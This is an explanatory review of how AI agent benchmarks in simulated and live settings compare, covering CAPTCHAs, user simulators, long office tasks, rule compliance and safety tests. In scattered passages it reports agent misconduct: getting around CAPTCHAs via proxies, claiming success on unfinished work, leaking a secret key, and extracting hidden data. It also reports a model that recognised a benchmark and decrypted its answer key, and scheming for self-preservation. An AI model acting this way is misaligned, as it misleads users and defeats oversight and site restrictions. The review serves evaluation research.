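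Anupam and colleagues built a platform to find out which of these features cause trouble. People submitted their own tasks, two randomly chosen models attempted each one, and the person who submitted it voted for the better result and commented on individual steps. The comments on 109 such comparisons pointed to recurring problems with pop-ups and CAPTCHAs. The researchers then wrote larger sets of tasks for two sites that reliably produced these obstacles.

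The BBC's website showed a privacy notice that covered part of the page. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, never detected the notice in 80 tasks, but it marked its tasks as completed more often than any other model. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misled users, but they did not report whether its answers were wrong. An agent that uses a page's code may be able to read headlines behind a banner.

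Expedia blocked the agents with a CAPTCHA. In 220 tasks, most models tried a direct link, a Google search or a new browser tab, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet often switched to another travel site. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of workarounds, including a public proxy server and the Internet Archive. Anupam and colleagues count this variety as a strength, but Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. The disagreement matters for scoring, because a test that rewards agents for trying to get around a CAPTCHA also rewards them for ignoring a site's restrictions.

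### Filling in a form without sending it

A test on real sites can't let agents place hundreds of orders or apply for real jobs. In ClawBench, a person first completes each task and identifies the request to the site's server that would finalize the task. When an agent triggers that request, the test software saves its contents and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges the run by comparing the saved request and a recording of the run with the person's version.

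Of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks were not solved by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but human reviewers scored it slightly higher, at 34.6%, so there is no sign that it inflated its own score.

Some agents got stuck at bot detection, and some refused harmless requests. Many filled in the form correctly enough to reach the last page but didn't press the final button. ClawBench counts this as a failure, although plenty of users would want an assistant to check with them before spending their money. The low scores reflect caution and blocked access as well as a lack of skill.

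### When the site refuses

Most tests compare agents on the same websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared websites by sending the same two automated visitors, which openly identified themselves, to 555 sites belonging to clients of two payment processors. Neither visitor could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

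The study also examined four large companies more closely. Three of them blocked the declared visitors from the pages with the actual offers. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read those pages at all three. An agent's result can thus depend on how it identifies itself, regardless of how well it plans or reads.

An agent that can access a live website may still not find the information it needs there. One resort's page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax. No agent could have worked out from this page whether a stay would fit a fixed budget, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out. When builders create an online shop for a closed environment, they normally make sure that the answer exists.

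Researchers count these obstacles in different ways:

- Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against bots.
- Akkil and colleagues let a person solve a CAPTCHA if the task requires that site, and they allow another attempt after an outage.
- Zhang and colleagues generally count a blocked run as a failure.
- The developers of two earlier agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, also counted CAPTCHAs as failures on WebVoyager. Most other developers did not report what they did.

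Counting a run as a failure when the site blocks the agent makes sense if the score is meant to show what a user would get, since an agent blocked by Expedia can't find a hotel there. But it adds noise to comparisons between two models, because a site may block one run and allow the next.

### Tasks that expire

Live tasks also expire. *WebCanvas* (2024) took 780 tasks from Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of recorded pages, and tried them on the current sites. Within about a year of the collection's release, 96 of the tasks (12%) had expired. *WebCanvas* dropped another 142 because the task was ambiguous or its key steps were hard to define, which left 542.

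Xue and colleagues later checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found problems with 47%. This figure includes tasks where only the recorded solution was out of date, and an agent free to choose its own route might still have completed some of those. The figure is therefore not the share of tasks that had become impossible, though people often read it that way.

More than 75 of WebVoyager's tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel search in Bali for January 1 to 4, 2024. Evaluators have to replace these dates once they pass, and the new dates affect the difficulty, because an agent may need to click through a calendar month by month. Akkil and colleagues instead set the dates relative to the day of the test, so that the hotel stay always starts 20 days later.

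Such changes make progress hard to track. Operator scored 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web in early 2025. When Kapoor and colleagues later ran newer models on the same benchmark for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold. GPT-5 is unlikely to be the weaker model, but the scaffold, the grading and changes to the websites could all have contributed to the lower score.

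Repeating a test would reduce some of this uncertainty, but live runs are expensive. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per ClawBench task, or about $1,150 for one pass through the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues give cost as a reason for running few repeated trials.

### Grading answers that keep changing

WebVoyager's developers expected the answers to only 22.3% of its tasks to stay the same. Most live tests of this kind therefore rely on people or LLMs to judge the results. Yuan and colleagues cite BrowserArena as evidence that LLM judges are unreliable, because GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time.

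That number deserves less weight than it gets. It comes from 25 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 83%. The judge also had to pick the better of two runs or declare a tie, not decide whether an agent completed a task. When Anupam and colleagues showed the same 25 pairs to new people, the majority agreed with the original votes only 63.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. With ties removed, the two groups agreed every time.

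Xue and colleagues used a judge they call WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts in 85.7% of cases, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method using the same model. WebVoyager's method takes into account the agent's final message, in which agents sometimes claim to have done things they didn't do.

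### Claimed and re-measured success

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were this good and tested six of them on Online-Mind2Web. Its 300 tasks are a mix of Mind2Web tasks that still worked, rewritten ones, and 75 new ones for popular sites. Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

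The table sets the results for three of the agents beside the WebVoyager scores that Akkil and colleagues collected from their developers.

| Agent | Claimed on WebVoyager | Measured on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Browser Use and Agent-E did not improve on SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 that scored 30.7%. Only Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 (56.3%) were clearly better. Both completed most of the easy tasks, which took a person five steps or fewer, but did much worse on longer ones. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

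Part of the gap comes from easier tasks in WebVoyager. To show this, Xue and colleagues built an agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The ban on Google Search and the stricter human grading probably account for another part. The gap is evidence of how much the choice of tasks and grader affects scores. Because both benchmarks use live sites, it isn't evidence that live sites are harder than copies.

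Akkil and colleagues stayed closer to the original test. They reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks and looked at how developers had used them. The developers of Browser Use had removed 55 tasks as impossible, but many of these were only difficult. They had also rechecked by hand only the runs that their automatic grader did not pass, so their corrections could only raise the score. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, had changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars.

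Emergence WebVoyager, a revised version of WebVoyager, has 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and human graders follow written criteria. Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. Operator's success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com.

The revision also made the test harder, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the difference. About 15% of the original tasks were very easy. If Operator had solved all of those, its score on the rest would have been (87 − 15) ÷ 85, or about 85%. About 10% of the revised tasks are especially hard. If Operator had failed all of them, it would still have scored about 76%. The remaining seven or eight points must come from something else, such as the stricter grading, the named websites or the different mix of sites. Emergence AI, where most of the researchers work,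 makes Agent-E and so has an interest in how its competitors score.

### The same agents on a copy and on the real site

The oldest and cleanest comparison of a simulated website with live ones dates from 2022, when Yao and colleagues took agents trained in WebShop, their simulated shop, and ran them on Amazon and eBay without further training. They gave the agents 100 of WebShop's test instructions and scored the chosen products by hand, using WebShop's scoring formula.

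| Shopper | Success in WebShop | Success on Amazon | Success on eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (search the full request, take the first product) | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Agent trained on human demonstrations | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Same agent with added reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 50% (average), 59.6% (experts) | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents did almost as well on Amazon as in the WebShop simulation. Even the drop on eBay could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 21 successes in 100 runs is about 14% to 30%. People also did much worse on eBay than on Amazon, so the agents' lower score there doesn't necessarily mean they adapted badly. The fixed rule did better on Amazon than in WebShop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine.

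This is good evidence that practice in a copy can carry over to the real site, but the conditions were favorable. WebShop's products came from Amazon, and the agents only had to search, click and choose. The score didn't cover logging in, entering an address or paying, the steps ClawBench's agents had so much trouble with.

Newer comparisons of closed and live tests change more than the setting. Zhang and colleagues stress that the models they tested score far higher on WebArena and OSWorld than on ClawBench, but ClawBench also has different tasks and a different scaffold, and GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs early. Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not suggest that live tests are harder. According to figures that Xue and colleagues quote from earlier work, people judged 55.1% of its runs on a set of WebArena tasks successful, almost the same as the 56.3% for Claude Computer Use 3.7 on the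 live Online-Mind2Web. The live test looks about as hard as WebArena if people grade the WebArena runs, but much easier if WebArena's own grader does, since that grader had passed only 30.8%.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by bringing a single feature of the live web into a closed environment. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, wrote 355 tasks for their own copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress. Agents first learned reusable procedures on one version of each site. They then attempted the same tasks on that version and on another one, with or without added disturbances. One method, called ASI, had these success rates:

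| Disturbance | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 41.8% |
| Altered layout and page code | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| Pop-ups that block the page | 24.4% | 15.8% |

Pop-ups hurt performance far more than a new version of the site did. Chen and colleagues present this as a problem for learned procedures, but ASI used one of its stored procedures less than once in every three tasks. Most of the loss probably came from pop-ups intercepting ordinary clicks, which would affect other agents too. The effect may differ in size on real sites, because the researchers chose how often the pop-ups appeared. They also used fairly small or cheap models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may close pop-ups easily.

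### Fixing the collection of pages

Another compromise, for tests of web research, is to have the agent search a fixed collection of real web pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for 830 of BrowseComp's questions. The paper objects to live search because search services change over time and don't reveal how they choose results, so two teams can't run the same test. It also objects that if an agent's score improves, nobody can tell whether the model or the search engine caused the improvement.

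The fixed collection has 100,195 documents, or about 120 per question. Some contain human-verified evidence for an answer, and others look relevant but don't help. Evaluators can change either the model or the search method while keeping the other fixed, and check whether the agent found the right documents and cited them. The benchmark remains in use, and *CORE* (2026), a study of search methods for research agents, runs all 830 questions.

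Even when every agent has the same search tool, the content of the web pages can differ from one run to the next. In their position paper on what agent scores mean, Zhu and colleagues give the example of BFCL V4, a test of tool use that standardizes the tools for searching and opening pages.

A fixed collection makes the search easier in some ways. The evidence is always in the collection, and 100,195 documents are a tiny part of the web. *CORE* also uses a version that moves the questions to a separately built collection of about 553 million documents. That version keeps a question only if automatic checks, an independent agent and human reviewers all confirm that the collection supports every step of the reasoning. The larger collection is much closer to the web in size, but the agent still never encounters recently changed pages or sites that block it.

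### The realism objection and a reply

Critics argue that closed environments sacrifice too much realism. Yuan and colleagues find the sites in such tests too clean and write that closed environments systematically overstate how robust agents are. Anupam and colleagues add that these benchmarks cover too few websites to be good tests of agents for the real web. The pop-up results from SkillShift-Bench support the claim about robustness, at least for weaker models. The claim about coverage is harder to dispute, since building copies of 144 commercial sites takes more work than testing agents on the live sites, as ClawBench does.

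Zhu and colleagues reply that the two settings support different claims, so neither can replace the other. A closed environment or a fixed collection provides the matching conditions needed to compare models. Live sites can be used to compare complete agents, provided that every agent faces the same kind of tasks and the same access rules, grader and budget. They compare a controlled test of models to a wind tunnel, where engineers can find the better of two wings under the tunnel's conditions but can't guarantee how either will perform elsewhere.

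The reply is a convincing defense of using closed tests to compare models. It doesn't justify treating a score of 80% in a closed environment as an 80% chance of success on real websites, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that it does. But the critics' objection also applies, less strongly, to the live tests they prefer, because evaluators leave out cases that are hard to test but that an assistant's users will run into. WebVoyager's developers left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA, AssistantBench includes only questions whose answers don't change, and ClawBench excludes tasks that need a code sent to a phone.

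Zhu and colleagues also describe how to measure the effect of the setting. An evaluator would run the same agent on the live web, on a fixed snapshot and on snapshots from several dates, and report the range of scores. Comparing one agent's BrowseComp score with another agent's BrowseComp-Plus score can't isolate this effect, because both the agent and the setting differ.

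## Which parts of an assistant's job do closed environments leave out?

People give unclear instructions, change their minds, and forget to mention rules they expect an assistant to know. Many of the tasks they assign take hours, and afterwards they rely on the assistant's account of what it did. Closed environments leave out or simplify most of this. Since 2024, researchers have been adding the missing parts and measuring how much the scores change.

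### Real customers and simulated ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer instead. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks by chatting with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

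The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in 77.8% of its conversations with the easiest one.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and nothing else. Asked later which order it was, the same person wrote "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The pattern holds across the whole set of conversations:

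| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts come from crude word lists, but the differences are too large for that to explain them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the agent, because they volunteer information early and rarely push back when the agent makes a mistake.

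A simulator can also make the test too hard. Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or human-like behavior, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes confused its role with the agent's, which made it impossible for the agent to help. A simulator that was too helpful in some conversations and confused in others could match the human success rate by accident.

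### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions with a single simulator. They first ran every τ-bench shop task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

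To compare the two kinds of customer, the researchers took the gap in success at each level of difficulty and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. For American participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

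The first of those results is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because five simulated runs had failed, which is a small sample. A task with a true success rate of 31% will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time (0.69⁵), so some of these tasks would probably have looked easier if the researchers had repeated the simulated runs. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although it comes from only three tasks.

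The study also found that the agent served some people much worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of the speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's calibration error was larger for the second group (20.3 points against 11.7). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was almost 19 points, though the smaller group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single score, so it can't show differences between groups of users.

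The choice of model that simulates the customer also affects the agent's score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Simulated and human customers also lead to different diagnoses of why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with each and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution, even though misunderstanding was the more common problem with people.

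In both studies, however, the participants were acting out a sheet of instructions, and some of their mistakes must have come from misreading it. Someone who really wants to return an air purifier has no instructions to misread. The success rates with human participants may therefore underestimate how well the agent would do with actual customers, who would also be more impatient and have something at stake.

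### Why a more human customer may be a worse test

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by making the simulated customer act more like a person. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but twice as uncertain as people were. Its calibration error, measured in a similar way to the one above, rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

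*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 of the human conversations from the 451-person study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 Mini playing the customer, a method called PPol, which generates detailed personas, produced the customers that an LLM judge found hardest to tell from people. But the agent's success rate with these customers differed from the human figure by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 points when the simulator used the benchmark's ordinary prompt and no persona. A persona can make a simulated customer sound human while also making the task harder or easier than it is with real people.

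Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the customer's style, then turns those numbers into written instructions for a simulator. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 12. With GPT-5.4 Mini it made almost no difference, and with a small Llama model the ordinary prompt came closest. They recommend checking a simulator directly against human outcomes. They did not test whether a better simulator also ranks agents more accurately, and the ranking matters more to most users of a benchmark than the exact percentage.

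Reported error rates for simulated customers vary widely. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a newer member of the τ-bench family, two annotators read 194 conversations and found only four with a critical customer error, meaning one that could have stopped a competent agent from succeeding. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that with existing simulators, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes came in conversations where the customer had broken its own rules, for example by giving away key information too soon. These results are compatible because a customer who helps the agent too much doesn't stop it from succeeding, so the *τ-Knowledge* annotators had no reason to count such cases as critical. A low rate of critical errors is good evidence that the test isn't unfair to agents, but the test could still be too easy.

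Long requests make the problem worse. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) counted a simulated conversation as valid only if the customer sounded natural and conveyed everything in the task. The best simulator managed this 36.6% of the time with five pieces of information to convey, and 12.6% of the time with seven. GPT-5.6 Luna produced no valid conversations with seven. No single measure catches every failure. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulators with 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. Measures of only one level, such as the overall pattern of interaction, could miss a simulated user pursuing the wrong goal.

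Closed environments can exclude some customer behavior by design. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench tells its simulated customer to end the conversation only when its goal is satisfied, whereas a real customer may give up and shop elsewhere. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) built simulated customers to be hard to deal with while still giving the agent all the information it needs, and agents did worse with them. Only describing the difficult behavior in the simulator's prompt had much less effect.

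### What customers think of the result

Participants in the 451-person study also judged whether the agent had done the task, and they often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They rated the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed.

The grader is still useful because it checks the database, which customers can't see. A customer may leave happy although the agent charged the wrong card. Some of the passed conversations were correct refusals, which a customer may well count as failures. But the version of τ-bench in this study had many faulty answer keys, so the people must sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the grader. Whichever side was wrong, the ratings for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same in passed and failed conversations, so a τ-bench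 score carries almost no information about whether customers liked dealing with the agent.

### A job that takes an hour and a half

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. In OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab published in June 2026 with 108 tasks, the median task takes about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps on the older tasks.

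In one task, the agent has to submit a claim for travel expenses. It must read a guide to find the right account codes, collect receipts from an email inbox, match them with charges in a bank account, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it is working, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also contradict each other on one point, which the agent has to ask the user about before submitting.

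This environment is still closed. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 web services, including the email, bank and team chat, and a script sends the new messages. When the agent asks a question, a language model answers from a fixed set of facts. The design shows that a closed environment can include hidden information, interruptions and questions. Builders of earlier environments left these out because they take a lot of work to build and are hard to grade.

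Each task is graded on an average of about 27 checkpoints, which test the final state of the files and services. An LLM judge decides about 12% of the total score, for matters such as whether an email is appropriate. The agent gets a partial score, which is the weighted share of checkpoints it passed, and is credited with full completion only if it passed all of them.

| Model at launch | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
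|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

On OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the first benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5%. The score fell to 20.6% partly because full marks require meeting every requirement. An agent that meets each of 27 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). But the agents fell far short of 95%. Claude Opus 4.8 got full marks on 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% overall, so it must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish (34.2 ÷ 79.4), usually missing much more than a last detail.

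Agents did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 steps to 500 didn't help. Many tasks that people find quick were also hard for agents. In one of them, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent clicks where a screenshot showed the close button, but by then the button has moved.

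### How the long jobs failed

XLANG Lab read the trajectories and found that the agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough. They failed at keeping track of the job:

- **Lost constraints.** Agents forgot a required file format or naming rule, or exact amounts that they had read hundreds of steps earlier.
- **Missed news.** In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later one changed the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents carried on with the old plan.
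- **Guessing instead of asking.** In a visa application with missing financial evidence, the weaker runs submitted an incomplete form when they could have asked the user for the document.
- **No final check.** Agents submitted the expense claim without confirming that its fields were right. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

The two leading models failed in different ways. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked in the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

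The evidence for the general pattern is better than the evidence for each item on the list. OSWorld 2.0 still gives little weight to two situations that an office assistant meets every day. Only ten of its 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only six call for a question to the user.

### Later scores of 60% to 78%

Within months, developers were reporting much higher scores. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (August 2026) described a 73% "success rate" for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and took it to mean that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention. Compared with the 20.6% from June, that would be a very large improvement.

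The 73% is a partial score. A tracker from Steel.dev lists both results where the developers have published them:

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI |
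| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |

Sai left about 72% of the tasks at least partly unfinished. It had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks, so the two measures can rank agents differently. Epoch AI reports full completion in its chart, while Steel.dev ranks by partial score because that measure separates the systems better. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard shows both measures in separate columns, which is the safest practice.

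On a like-for-like basis, the full completion rate has therefore risen from 20.6% in June to about 32%, or to 41.7% if Claude Fable 5.1 is included. The 41.7% figure should be treated with caution because Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks that runs offline, and the benchmark had a new release in August. Even so, a rise of half or more in a few months is fast progress on tasks this long.

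Which figure matters depends on the job. Someone who asked for a slide deck may be glad to get one that is three-quarters done. An expense claim with the wrong total has to be corrected, and finding the mistake may take as long as filling in the form.

### Does the agent report what it did?

An unfinished job does less damage if the assistant says what is missing. Most benchmarks grade only the files or the database, so an agent gets the same score whether it reports a problem or claims success.

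Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) examined both. The firm wrote 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent got a short brief and some files, worked only from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and ended the run when it judged the work complete. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

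GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% on the office tasks. They lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a perfect score on the other 50. The firm tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way that would separate the best models. These scores are consistent with the low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 because the office tasks are much shorter, nothing changes while the agent works, and the brief and files contain what it needs.

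But when an agent made a mistake, the user would rarely have learned of it. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. These figures combine several models, so the rate for any one of them may differ.

Artificial Analysis found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in the seven models it examined closely. An agent that reads a 3 as an 8 doesn't detect the mistake, so it would go too far to call its false report dishonest. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt, so a second check by the same model would often repeat the error. When the firm ran the tasks with code tools instead of the browser, the best models scored two or three points higher at a third to a half of the cost, since a program that opens the file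 directly doesn't have to read numbers off a picture.

An assistant that gets 2% of files wrong without warning can be more troublesome for an employer than one that gets 5% wrong but reliably flags the doubtful ones. With the first, somebody has to check every file or accept that some are wrong, instead of checking only those flagged.

### Finishing the task within the rules

A company also expects an assistant to follow rules that are unrelated to its task. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) adds such rules to web tasks, many of which come from WebArena. It attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in a code-sharing site, a shop's management system and a customer database.

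The rules require an agent to ask before it deletes a customer's record, to stay out of pages it has no reason to visit, and never to invent a missing value such as a bank account number. The agent must also ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a form field. When rules conflict, the organization's come first, then the user's preferences, then the wording of the task. For example, if company policy requires new code repositories to be private, the agent must keep one private even when the user asks for a public one.

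Levy and colleagues call their main measure completion under policy. For each task,

completion under policy = task completed × no rule broken

where both values are 0 or 1. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. In other words, 38% of the apparent successes involved a violation. On tasks with a single rule, completion under policy was 18.2%, and on tasks with five or more it was 7.1%. Part of that decline may come from the tasks themselves, because those with many rules could also be harder to complete.

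These agents ran on GPT-4o, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models break fewer rules, as Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench's airline tasks. The measure is still useful because it gives no credit to an agent that breaks a rule to get the job done or stays safe by doing nothing.

OSWorld 2.0 provides more recent evidence of harmful side effects, which XLANG Lab checked for in some tasks. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site and published a secret access key with it. Another noticed that only 398 megabytes of disk space were left, but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. A third met an unexpected prompt in an office program and repeatedly shut the program down, ignoring its warnings about recovering documents.

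The team also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. It treats both behaviors as safety concerns. That is fair when an agent gets around a barrier, but reading a page's code is often just a faster way to do harmless work, so these figures don't measure how often the agents did harm.

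### Do safer-looking results come from simpler tests?

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, 34 of which use a simple sandbox. They concluded that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

The clearest example is OpenAgentSafety, the most realistic of the group according to the review. It gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging program inside containers. In tasks where harm was possible, agents behaved unsafely 50% to 86% of the time, even when the user's request was innocent. In ToolEmu, an older benchmark where GPT-4 simulates the results of the agent's actions, the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

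That comparison can't establish that realism caused the difference. The two benchmarks have different tasks, models and definitions of unsafe behavior, and 23.9% is the best agent's result, not a typical one. A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks in a simple environment and a detailed one. Realism could plausibly have contributed, though, because an agent with a real browser and command line has more ways to do damage than one with five imitation tools. Small changes to a set-up can also have large effects. In one of the reviewed studies, removing a single tool cut the rate at which agents schemed, for instance to preserve themselves or acquire resources, from 59% to 3%.

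A low rate of harm can also reflect a lack of ability. WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, found that attackers could often get an agent to start on a harmful plan, but the agent lacked the ability to finish it. The paper calls this "security by incompetence", and this protection will disappear as agents improve. In addition, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety and not whether the agent did anything useful, so an agent that refuses every request can get an excellent score.

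Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. Some disagreement is to be expected because the four benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still follow hidden instructions. But the low agreement means that a good score on one benchmark is not enough to call a model "safe".

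### Models that recognize a test

Even a detailed copy may differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. For example, the customers may have odd names, the inbox may be too tidy, or the question may read like a contrived puzzle. The review by Li and colleagues lists as a risk that an agent could behave well during an evaluation and pursue other aims once in use.

In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two questions, after long searches had failed, the model suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark without being told its name, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it.

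This had almost no effect on the score, because two of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are worth only 0.16 points. Recognizing a test doesn't normally help a model pass it either. For example, a spreadsheet formula is right or wrong regardless of whether the model treats the request as real. Recognition distorts a capability score only if it leads the model to the answers, as it did here, or if the model deliberately underperforms.

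Results about conduct are less reliable than results about skill when an agent thinks someone is grading it, because the agent could choose to behave differently, for example by asking before it deletes a record or by admitting a mistake. A low rate of violations in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct in real use than a high score on spreadsheet tasks is of skill.

OpenAI has tried to get around this with what it calls production evaluations. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, deletes the last reply and has a new model write a replacement. OpenAI found that its models took these conversations for tests less often than they did conversations written for testing. The method works best for a single reply. An agent that clicks, orders and deletes needs a website or database that responds to its actions, and evaluators have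 to simulate it because the original has since changed.

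## How well do scores in closed environments predict real work?

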